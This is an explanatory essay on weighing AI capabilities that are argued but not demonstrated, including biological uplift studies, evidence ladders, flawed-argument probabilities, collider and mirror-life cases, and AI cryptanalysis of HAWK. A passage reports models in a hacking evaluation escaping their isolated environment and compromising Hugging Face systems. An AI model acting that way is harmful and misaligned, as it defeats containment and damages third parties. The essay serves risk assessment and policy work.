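# Judging Dangerous AI Capabilities That Are Argued from Theory but Not Demonstrated

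## What it means for a capability to be argued but not shown

AI developers, outside reviewers and governments sometimes have to make decisions about a harmful ability that no one has seen an AI system use. A biologist may argue that a new language model knows enough to coach an amateur through growing a dangerous virus. A mathematician may prove that a faster attack on an encryption scheme exists. No one has done the harmful thing in either case, and in the biologist's case trying would be illegal. The developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and a reviewer has to judge whether the evidence is good enough to act on.

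Companies already make decisions about capabilities that have not been demonstrated. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies, including Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models could give that help.

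### Five terms

A *dual-use capability* is something an AI system can do that serves both legitimate work and serious harm. Finding flaws in software is an example, since maintainers who want to repair a flaw and intruders who want to exploit it both have to find it first. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines from the US standards agency NIST, counts a large general-purpose model as dual-use if it performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to public safety, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. The second condition extends the definition to capabilities that testers have not observed.

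A *capability threshold* is a level of capability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve company policies, nine of which contain such thresholds. Anthropic's policy, in the version METR quotes, sets one at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) treat such a threshold as a stand-in for what people really care about, the likelihood and severity of harm. They would prefer in principle to set limits on risk directly, but they think risk estimates for AI are still too unreliable to base the decision on.

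*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. A model that fails a hacking exercise in a chat window may complete it once testers give it a command line, better instructions and some further training. NIST advises testers to do all of this, and then to allow for whatever an attacker with more time or money could add. Even so, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

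*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other tools they have. One study, which the Washington think tank CSIS describes in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, asked non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with those who had only the internet. (Odds are not probabilities. If 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 34 percent, not 47.)

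In *external review*, people outside the company assess a developer's evidence. Academic cryptographers have long reviewed one another's work in the same way. In 2024 a researcher announced a quantum attack on lattice problems, the mathematics behind much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Schneier (2024) recounts in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* that eight days later two other researchers independently found a small but critical mistake, and the attack as written did not work.

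### Four claims inside one sentence

"This model could help someone make a weapon" combines at least four claims, and people who argue about it are often arguing about different ones.

The most general claim is that the harm is possible in principle. For example, viruses that cause pandemics exist in nature, and a skilled laboratory can grow some of them. This is true whether or not anyone builds another AI model, so a reviewer learns nothing from evidence for it about the model under evaluation.

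A separate claim is that this model can contribute to serious harm. This is difficult to establish because such harm usually takes a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only a few of them. NIST notes that the rest often require physical infrastructure, a means of distribution or complicated work in the physical world. For example, CSIS observes that a model can explain uranium enrichment well without providing the centrifuges needed to do it.

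Another claim is that a realistic user could obtain the contribution. An expert who already knows the answer can get good advice from a model and discard the bad, but a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice that a step is wrong. CSIS therefore proposes measuring how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a specified harmful outcome. NIST suggests profiles to test against, such as a lone actor with little expertise, an individual with a doctorate in a relevant field, or an organised group with some money. The result can differ between these profiles even with the same model. It also depends on safeguards, because a user who cannot get past them cannot obtain the contribution.

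The last claim is that the model's contribution exceeds what other tools already give. Whether it does depends heavily on the choice of baseline. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's uses a baseline without generative AI. NIST tells evaluators to include existing AI models among the tools an attacker already has. Suppose a developer finishes a model that gives novices real help, but no more than a rival's model that anyone can already use. The uplift is large against the 2021 baseline but roughly zero against NIST's. Both figures are useful, because NIST's baseline isolates what this release would change, while a fixed one shows when a series of releases, each slightly better than the last, has added up to a big change.

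All four claims have to hold before the worry is justified, so confidence in the whole should be lower than confidence in its best-supported part. In an invented example, a reviewer is 90 percent sure that the harm is possible, 70 percent sure that the model can contribute, 50 percent sure that a realistic user could get the contribution, and 50 percent sure that it beats the alternatives, with each estimate assuming that the earlier claims hold. She should put about 16 percent on the full claim (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5). That is far below 90 percent, though it may still be intolerable if the harm is a pandemic.

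Separating the claims also helps show where experts disagree. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) attributes much of the dispute among experts to how they interpret models' abilities, such as scientific reasoning, and how they think those abilities turn into risk. Two experts can agree about what information a model can provide and still disagree about what a malicious user could do with it.

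### A ladder of evidence

Evidence for a capability can be ranked by how much a reviewer still has to infer after seeing it.

| Rung | What exists | What a reviewer must still infer |
|---|---|---|
| Argument alone | Reasoning from trends, known components or expert opinion | Nearly everything about the actual model |
| Proof | A mathematical demonstration that a method works | Whether it works at the sizes and costs found in practice |
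| Computer design | A candidate molecule, genome or attack plan | Whether the thing works once someone builds it |
| Proxy experiment | A result on a harmless substitute for the dangerous task | Whether the substitute is close enough |
| Controlled trial | A comparison of people working with and without the AI system | Whether the participants and tasks resemble real attackers and real attacks |
| Observed use | A record of people or systems using the capability outside a test | How common it is, and how much the AI added |

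A *demonstrated capability* is one that someone has observed under conditions close enough to real use that little inference is needed. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) gives an example. Anthropic researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The finding affected no system in production, but the scheme and the weakness were both real, so nobody had to reason from a substitute to conclude that the model could help find such weaknesses.

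At the lower levels of evidence, success at one level may not carry over to the next. CSIS describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300, of which 16 were viable. No one could have identified those 16 from the designs alone. Similarly, after the virus-protocol study, a laboratory trial with 153 participants using mid-2025 models found that AI had no significant effect on completing work with several stages. Writing a good protocol therefore doesn't show that a model can help someone complete the laboratory work. Proofs can also overstate practical capability. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, called the attack on lattice encryption that Anthropic published in November 2026 "faster only on paper".

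The ranking is by distance from real harm, not by certainty. A correct proof is more certain than any trial about the thing it proves, but it can establish that an attack is possible in principle without showing whether a realistic user could carry it out. A trial with novices gives direct evidence on that question, though only for the tasks and models tested. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to get from test results to real-world effects among the matters on which the field has no consensus.

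### Why nobody simply climbs to the top

The obvious way to settle whether a model has a dangerous capability is to test it, but for the worst harms a direct test is ruled out. An international treaty has banned the development of biological weapons since 1975. A company that had novices try to make a pandemic virus, to see whether its model helped, would be doing what it was worried about. NIST warns that realistic imitation of malicious actors may be "prohibitively dangerous or unethical". It adds that governments closely guard information about such weapons, so a developer may lack the expertise even to design a realistic test.

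Testing is less restricted in computing than in biology. With the owner's permission, testers can attack a real computer system, and NIST counts this as a close match for actual misuse. In biology the nearest equivalent is a substitute, such as helping someone synthesise a safe agent with properties similar to a dangerous one. A reviewer should therefore expect cyber evidence to rank higher on the ladder than biological evidence, and should not conclude from this that cyber capabilities are more dangerous.

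Even in computing, realistic tests can go wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS concludes from this that safe tests cannot and should not perfectly reproduce real networks and laboratories. But if we wait until a capability is observed in use, someone may already have been hurt by the time the evidence arrives.

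### Proceed, restrict or verify

When the evidence for a capability is incomplete, a decision-maker can *proceed*, *restrict* or *verify*. Proceeding means training the model, releasing it or publishing the finding. Restricting means limiting access, adding safeguards or withholding the model or finding altogether. Verifying means delaying while someone tests a specified question.

Delaying a model's release helps verify a capability only if the time is used to test for it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company postponed a release to give its researchers time to develop new protections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if progress by January did not satisfy the company. Because the purpose was to build safeguards, the delay was a restriction rather than verification. Verification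 needs a question about the model, such as whether a novice with it can complete specified laboratory steps more often than a novice without it, and a test whose result could change the decision. Without both, a delay will end when the scheduled time is up or the company decides to stop waiting, and nobody will have learned whether the model has the capability.

A developer can also combine these courses of action by releasing a model to a small group of vetted users, restricting everyone else's access, and running a trial in the meantime. NIST recommends considering much the same options when a developer cannot adequately manage a risk: adding safeguards, taking more time to improve the estimate, or limiting the release further.

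Some decisions are easier to reverse than others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can later withdraw it. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them, and NIST notes that the options for rolling back the release are then severely limited. A published proof is just as hard to withdraw. Some decisions also have to be made before there is a model to test. Eight of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include conditions for halting development, and a developer deciding whether to start a large training run has to rely almost entirely on argument, trends and results from earlier models.

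### Two ways to be wrong

A decision-maker can err by restricting a harmless system or by releasing a dangerous one. A needless restriction loses the developer sales and deprives potential customers, including cyber defenders, of the model's help. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days, and CSIS argues against restricting cyber-capable models so heavily that attackers get them first. A mistaken release also hurts the developer, through lawsuits and a damaged reputation, but most of the harm falls on people who neither built nor used the model.

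A mistaken restriction is also harder to discover than a mistaken release. People may notice a mistaken release when it causes harm, but few people ever use a restricted system, so the fact that it was harmless tends to stay hidden. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Verification does not resolve this dilemma, because users may be restricted needlessly while the test runs, and a weak test can give false reassurance that leads to the release of a dangerous system.

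NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety between the risk a developer estimates before release and the risk the model may pose in use, because attackers can keep learning how to misuse a model after it is released. It advises considering a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain. Such a margin reduces dangerous releases but increases needless restrictions. Weighing one against the other requires a value judgment, and a company that makes it bears all of the lost sales but only part of the public harm. Koessler and colleagues therefore consider regulators, rather than developers, the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is too much.

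## How much a theoretical argument can establish

Before there is a model to test, a developer has to rely on reasoning. Physicists had to do the same before the first atomic explosion, as did the biologists who warned in 2024 against making bacteria with mirror-image chemistry. In both cases, people acted on the reasoning. Whether that reasoning deserved their trust depends on its assumptions, and the term "theoretical argument" covers at least five kinds of reasoning with different assumptions.

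### Five kinds of argument

A *formal proof* derives a conclusion from stated definitions, one checkable step at a time. If every step is right, no experiment can overturn the conclusion, but the definitions may not fit the world. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a search routine that came with the programming language Java for nine years and failed on very large lists. The computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved the underlying method correct, but his proof treated whole numbers as unlimited, and a computer stores them only up to a certain size. A proof can therefore be challenged by finding an error in one of the steps or a real case that breaks one of the definitions. Similarly, a proof that a faster attack on lattice encryption exists leaves open whether anyone could run it in practice.

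*Extrapolation* carries a past trend forward. It assumes that the causes of past growth will keep operating and that the measured quantity tracks the feared ability. Forecasters often start from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, an essay addressed to the effective altruism movement, objects that those tasks come from a limited domain. A computer can check programming answers automatically, which helps explain the fast progress there, and the essay argues that there is no reason to expect the same pace elsewhere. A forecaster should become less confident in the forecast if the growth slows, or if scores keep rising while performance at real jobs does not.

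*Inference from components* means concluding that the whole will work because its parts do. An analyst might observe that a model can design a DNA sequence, find a supplier and diagnose a failed laboratory step, and infer that it can guide a whole project. This assumes that the parts fit together and that none is missing. AI's help with writing in the virus-protocol study did not carry over to the bench in the later laboratory trial, which counts against this assumption. The whole can also exceed what the parts suggest. In 1954 American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers had left lithium-7 out of their model of the reactions, and it supplied most of the energy.

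*Threat modelling* sets out, step by step, how a particular cause would lead to a particular harm. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, lists five conditions for a particle collider to destroy the Earth by making "strangelets", lumps of hypothetical strange matter. Strange matter must be stable, it must have a negatively charged form, collisions in the machine must be able to produce that form, the lump must survive being slowed down by ordinary matter, and it must then convert ordinary nuclei in a runaway reaction. Refuting any one of these conditions rules out this scenario but not others, so the method assumes that the analyst has thought of the routes that matter. Where the threat is a person, the method also assumes that real attackers behave like the modelled one, and a record of attackers doing something else would count against that assumption.

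*Analogy* applies a conclusion from a known case to a new one, assuming the two are alike in every way that matters. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years at higher energies than any collider reaches, so physicists inferred that colliders are safe. But *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) acknowledges that new heavy particles made by a cosmic ray would fly off at high speed, while those made in a collider would tend to move slowly and might therefore stay inside the Earth. This difference weakens the analogy, so the physicists needed a further argument to address it.

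### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Someone who calculates the probability of a disaster has calculated it on the condition that the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues wanted the probability without that condition. Let X mean that the disaster happens, and let A mean that the argument is sound. X can happen with A true or with A false, and never both, so the two probabilities add:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

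By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) equals P(X|A) × P(A), where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. Rewriting the other term in the same way gives the formula:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The person making the argument supplies P(X|A). The reader has to supply everything else.

Suppose a developer argues that a new model has a 0.1 percent chance of having some dangerous capability. A reviewer thinks the argument is 95 percent likely to be sound, and would put the chance at 10 percent if it were not. The overall chance is then 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00595, or about 0.6 percent, six times the developer's figure. Most of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the developer refined the 0.1 percent estimate to 0.01 percent, the overall chance would fall only to about 0.5 percent.

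Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed matters more when the risk it states is smaller. Ord and colleagues consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They allow a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. For a stated risk of 10 percent, the same allowance would make no practical difference.

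It is hard to believe that any single argument has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, given how often errors occur in other careful work. One estimate is that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal faced the scrutiny that the top ones do, and most serious errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get doses wrong in roughly 1 to 2 percent of cases, even though they have every reason to get them right. These figures are rough stand-ins for the error rate of a risk assessment.

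It helps to ask separately whether the underlying theory, the model built on it and the calculation are adequate, because a reviewer who checks only the calculation will miss failures in the other two. Lord Kelvin relied on an inadequate theory when he estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years from its heat loss, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity was heating the planet. The Castle Bravo designers had an adequate theory but too narrow a model. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

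The chance that an argument is flawed limits how much a developer can prove with it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's illustrative sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event killing 1,000 people or more reaches one in ten million per year. Suppose a developer argues that a model falls well under that limit, and a reviewer allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of such an event if it is. Multiplying the two gives a yearly risk of at least one in a million, ten times the limit. To meet the limit, the developer would need separate lines of argument or reasons to think the model harmless even if the main argument fails.

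The formula can also mislead. P(X|not A) is usually the number that people know least about, and the result in the invented example depends heavily on it. Changing it from 10 percent to 1 percent makes the total 0.15 percent, and changing it to 50 percent makes the total 2.6 percent. A reviewer should therefore report a range. Reviewers can also wrongly conclude that the danger is real because the argument is unsound. The right value for P(X|not A) is whatever the reviewer would believe on learning that the argument had failed, which may still be very low. Soundness also comes in degrees. Many flaws barely change a conclusion, so Ord and colleagues ask whether a theory or model is adequate for the purpose rather than strictly correct.

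An argument for danger also has to be adjusted for the chance that it is wrong. Suppose an analyst argues that a model is 90 percent likely to have a dangerous capability. A reviewer gives the argument a 60 percent chance of being sound and would otherwise put the probability at 5 percent. The reviewer's overall estimate is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 56 percent. The adjustment lowers very high estimates like the analyst's and raises very low ones.

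### Chains and separate routes

Most arguments for danger depend on a chain of steps. If a harm needs five steps and each has an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent, so the harm is less likely than not even though each step is likely. Arguments for safety with many steps have the same weakness. One analysis of the risk from strangelets used about 30 steps to reach a probability below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3 percent, which is far larger than the probability the analysis reached.

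Multiplying the steps' probabilities can mislead when the steps are connected. The 33 percent is right if each 80 percent assumes that the earlier steps hold. But if someone judged each step in isolation and all five depend on one underlying fact, they may all hold or all fail, and the true figure could be as high as 80 percent. A critic can also make any claim look unlikely by splitting it into more steps (ten steps at 90 percent each give 35 percent), and an advocate can make it look likely by leaving steps out.

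A chain also describes only one way for the harm to happen, and the harm can be likely even when each way is unlikely. If there are three independent routes, each with a 33 percent chance of succeeding, the probability that all three fail is 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67, or about 30 percent, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 70 percent.

This calculation assumes that the routes are independent. Suppose all three require the model to give reliable laboratory advice, and there is a 50 percent chance that it can. Each route would then have a 66 percent chance of success if the advice is reliable and none if it isn't, and the chance that at least one route succeeds would fall from 70 percent to 48 percent. If the three routes are the same argument worded three ways, the chance is 33 percent. People who argue for a danger tend to list routes, while people who argue against it tend to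 list steps, so a reviewer usually has to add whichever is missing.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss atomic bombs. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of a bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to fuse more of them until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he told Horgan in a 1991 interview (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to take a train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the two men concluded they needed further experiments to be sure.

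The answer depends on whether the burning air gains energy faster than it loses it. Two nitrogen nuclei can release up to 17.7 million electronvolts when they fuse. The hot electrons in the air lose energy by giving off x-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a secret report in 1946, the year after the first test. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they estimated it from the size of the nucleus, which probably overstated the danger. Even so, they found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

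The ratio of losses to gains, called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter. It fell to about 1.6 just above a temperature of 10 MeV, which the report calls "disquieting" in a passage quoted in Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*. That margin is thin, but 10 MeV is more than 100 billion degrees, and nuclear explosions heat the air to only a few million. With still larger bombs, electrons would transfer energy to light and cool the air further, according to the report's abstract, which is reprinted in part in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

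Everyone who checked the idea worked for the bomb project. Physicists at Notre Dame ran secret accelerator experiments during the war that supported Compton's estimates of the energy loss, but the project had no measurement of nitrogen's fusion rate. An accelerator built at Oak Ridge to measure it began running in 1952, seven years after the first explosion. Alexander Zucker and his colleagues found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody had told them why the measurement mattered, so they could not lean towards a reassuring answer.

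Assuming an unfavourable value for an unknown number is a good way to argue from theory, because the conclusion then doesn't depend on knowing the true value. But it does not protect against a process that nobody has thought of. Kent notes that the 1946 report concedes this. The report mentions a remote chance that burning could spread in some more complicated way, and calls for more work because the argument was complex and the experimental basis poor.

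The story also includes a probability that nobody can trace to a calculation. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after learning that the odds of catastrophe were slightly under a set limit, which Kent gives as three in a million and Horgan as one in three million. Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood Compton. When Kent asked him through an intermediary about three in a million, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up on the spot, and called it far too large. Kent could find no basis for such a figure in the 1946 report, which is a reason to ask how any small probability was calculated.

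### Particle colliders

In 1999 physicists reviewed whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven could produce strangelets. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza and colleagues held that theory alone was enough to exclude a danger, but they also cited the Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic-ray bombardment as evidence. Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of exploding stars to estimate that the chance of a disaster over the machine's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million.

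Kent objected to how people read these figures. A bound of 2 in 100 million, applied to about six billion people, allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious bound Busza and colleagues gave allows 60,000. These are the largest risks consistent with the evidence, and Kent stresses that they are not estimates of the actual risk. Dar and colleagues had written that their result made it safe to run the machine for 500 million years, but over that period their own bound would allow a high probability of destroying the Earth. After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues withdrew their reassuring descriptions of the bounds and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable, but they still regarded the theoretical case as sufficient.

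After RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a deeper flaw. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because even if such disasters were common, observers would exist only on planets that had escaped them. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The experts had missed the flaw, which supports taking P(not A) seriously. But the repaired argument was at least as reassuring as the original, so the episode also shows how low P(X|not A) can be.

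By 2008 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was about to start the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Ellis and colleagues first compared the number of collisions it would produce with the number cosmic rays had already caused. Each of the two main detectors would record about 10^17 proton collisions over its planned life. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays of equal or higher energy have struck the Earth since it formed, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes, and the Sun about a billion.

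That left the difference in speed, which mattered most for microscopic black holes, and the physicists addressed it with a series of fallback arguments. In theory, such a black hole should decay almost at once. If that theory is wrong, the black hole should carry an electric charge, and billions of charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun long ago, without visible effect. If a black hole were both stable and neutral, ordinary planets might not stop a fast one, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to. In the scenarios where a black hole could destroy the Earth quickly, it would have destroyed those stars much faster, and astronomers can still see them. In the remaining scenarios, the Earth would last for billions of years. Ord and colleagues, who were otherwise critical of the safety case, praise this structure because each argument covers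 part of the risk that the previous one is wrong.

The new evidence on strangelets was experimental. Measurements at RHIC matched a simple model in which collisions act like a furnace at more than a trillion degrees, so making a strangelet would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Collisions at the LHC would be at least as hot and less likely to produce a strangelet. Ellis and colleagues also planned to test the furnace model in one of the first analyses of LHC data, since a thousand heavy-ion collisions would be enough for a first test.

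A panel of five scientists, including a Nobel laureate, then reviewed the work, and all 20 members of CERN's Scientific Policy Committee approved its conclusion, the CERN Courier reported. This was a serious check but not an entirely external one, because the committee advises CERN's own governing council. The committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* names the two papers the panel received, the safety review and a longer study of black holes. Michelangelo Mangano of CERN was an author of both. Kent had asked for people with no stake in the experiment to take part.

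Discussing the risk from the Large Hadron Collider, Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) replies that the chance of such an estimate being wrong is much larger than the estimate itself. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the probability of disaster given a flaw, must be below 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. They saw no basis for assuming so low a figure and wanted more work done before the collider started.

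The critics probably asked for too much here, because even if every safety argument failed, there would be little positive reason to expect a disaster. Under ordinary general relativity the LHC cannot make black holes, so a catastrophe would require extra dimensions of space, a failure of the theory that black holes decay, black holes that are neutral for some unexplained reason, and some reason why dense stars survive. Since it requires all of these, it is less likely than any one of them. Someone can defend a figure well under 0.15 percent on those grounds, but they need to write out the defence rather than just state 10^-40.

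### Mirror bacteria

The two physics cases ended with theorists arguing that a feared event would not happen. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued the opposite about a new kind of organism, in the *Science* article *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* and a technical report of about 300 pages. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and the group thought it would take at least a decade.

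The group inferred the danger mainly from separate points about how mirror bacteria would interact with other life. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or destroy mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect a mirror cell, and other predators might be unable to digest it. The cell could still feed, because some nutrients have no handedness. Together, these points suggest that mirror bacteria could spread through many environments and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The group did not calculate an overall probability. They said that they could not rule this outcome out, and recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe.

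The authors checked one another's reasoning across several fields, including immunology, ecology and synthetic biology. Some had been working towards mirror cells themselves, and their agreement carries extra weight because it went against their own research. They had observations only of the parts. Laboratory work had shown that mirror proteins resist the enzymes that break down normal ones and tend to provoke weak antibody responses, and that ordinary bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness. None of this establishes how a whole mirror cell would fare in a lung or in soil, where it might grow too slowly to matter.

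The threats to people, livestock and crops also all depend on the premise that defences against bacteria rely heavily on handedness, so one discovery could weaken all three. Scientists can test that premise with mirror molecules, which do not reproduce. The group did not ask to halt research on these molecules, which may be useful as medicines. Following its recommendation would mean giving up little at present because nobody can yet build the organism, so it is easier to accept on theory alone than a ban on something already in use.

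### A plausible story for almost any danger

Critics of theoretical arguments object that a clever person can construct a plausible path to nearly any disaster, and *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* applies this objection to AI risk. A story persuades because each event seems to follow from the last, but a different storyteller can always supply a different ending. Adding numbers does not necessarily help. The essay compares some AI forecasts to the budgets for a local railway, in which supporters and opponents adjust the expected passenger numbers until the project looks good or bad. It calls for studies that other researchers have scrutinised and replicated, and for especially strong ones when the claim is extraordinary.

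One objection is that if a large enough disaster justifies attention at any probability, then perhaps nobody should do anything. Ord and colleagues consider someone who fears that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answer that with no mechanism connecting the two, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two fears cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the objection has little bearing on AI, where the probabilities that people claim are far from tiny. That is true, but we still need to ask whether those probabilities are well founded.

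The main reply is that some dangers cannot safely be observed first. Nobody could have run a small trial of igniting the atmosphere. Under a rule that only replicated studies count, Teller's question would have counted for nothing until it was answered, and the decision to go ahead would have had no support either. One commenter on the essay argues that keeping the status quo is also a decision made under uncertainty. The author responds that money and effort spent on a speculative danger could have gone to a problem backed by solid evidence. Who should carry the burden of proof is a policy question that a theory of evidence does not settle.

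The critics are partly right about which stories deserve attention. A plausible chain of steps is easy to produce and should move a reviewer very little by itself. The chains about nitrogen, strangelets and mirror cells were different because each step was specific enough for someone to calculate or measure. In the two physics cases, physicists spent some time on the calculations and found strong evidence against the danger. A reviewer can therefore set a low standard for examining a specific mechanism and a much higher one for restricting something because of it. A story doesn't meet even the low standard if its author can't name a step that might turn out to be false.

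### A checklist for reviewers

Buhl and colleagues ask that a safety case state its scope, its objectives, its arguments and its evidence. A reviewer can ask the same of an argument for danger, and then work through the following:

- Write the conclusion as a claim about a named system, a type of user and a period of time.
- Identify the kind of argument, and have its author name an observation that would change their mind.
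- List the steps, giving each a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold. Look for missing steps, and for other routes to the same harm.
- Where there are several routes, find the assumptions that they share.
- Estimate the chance that the argument is unsound and what you would then believe. Give the total as a range.
- Check whether each number is an estimate or an upper bound, and ask to see how its author got it.
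- Have someone with no stake in the decision redo the calculation, and have someone else try to break the argument.
- Find the weakest step that anyone can safely measure, and try to get the measurement before the decision.

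## Proved in mathematics but not practical: the cryptography findings of 2026

In 2026, AI models found several weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption. One finding weakened a real scheme by an amount anyone could calculate. Another is a proof of an attack that is faster only at sizes far larger than any in use. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept other findings secret, and outsiders can judge those only from what companies and officials disclose.

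### HAWK: damage that was easy to measure

Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength in bits. A scheme has 128 bits of security if the best known attack on it takes about 2^128 operations. HAWK, the signature scheme that Claude Mythos Preview attacked in July, was a candidate for a US standard. The Hacker News (2026) notes that NIST had advanced it in May, with eight other schemes, to the third round of its search for additional post-quantum signatures.

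The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that the attack roughly halves HAWK's bits of security. For a scheme that starts with 128 bits, that cuts the work from 2^128 operations to about 2^64, which is about 18 billion billion times less. Anthropic's code also broke a weakened version of HAWK, which the designers had published as a target, in a few hours. Doubling the key sizes could in theory have restored the lost strength, but it would have removed much of HAWK's efficiency advantage over its rivals, which was the main reason to use it. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to the trade site PostQuantum.com.

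The code ran, and the people with the most reason to defend HAWK gave it up, so outsiders had little left to infer. Green was most concerned that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only known tools that specialists had not combined in this way. Anthropic reported that the model, working with one researcher, needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Someone else with a similar model could probably have found the same attack.

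### Lattices and the standards that use them

As background to the second finding, most encryption on the internet relies on RSA or elliptic curves, which are based on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built one large enough, but NIST has already chosen replacements, called post-quantum standards, and the main ones rely on lattices.

A lattice is a regular grid of points. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, suggests picturing thousands of points on graph paper, then in three dimensions, then in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Anyone can find the grid point closest to a pencil mark on paper, but nobody knows a fast way to find the closest point in hundreds of dimensions without secret information about the grid.

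The standards use a closely related puzzle called *learning with errors*. A computer publishes a long list of equations that share a secret solution, but first it moves each answer up or down by a small random amount. School algebra would recover the secret if the answers were exact, but these small errors grow at each step of the algebra until they hide it.

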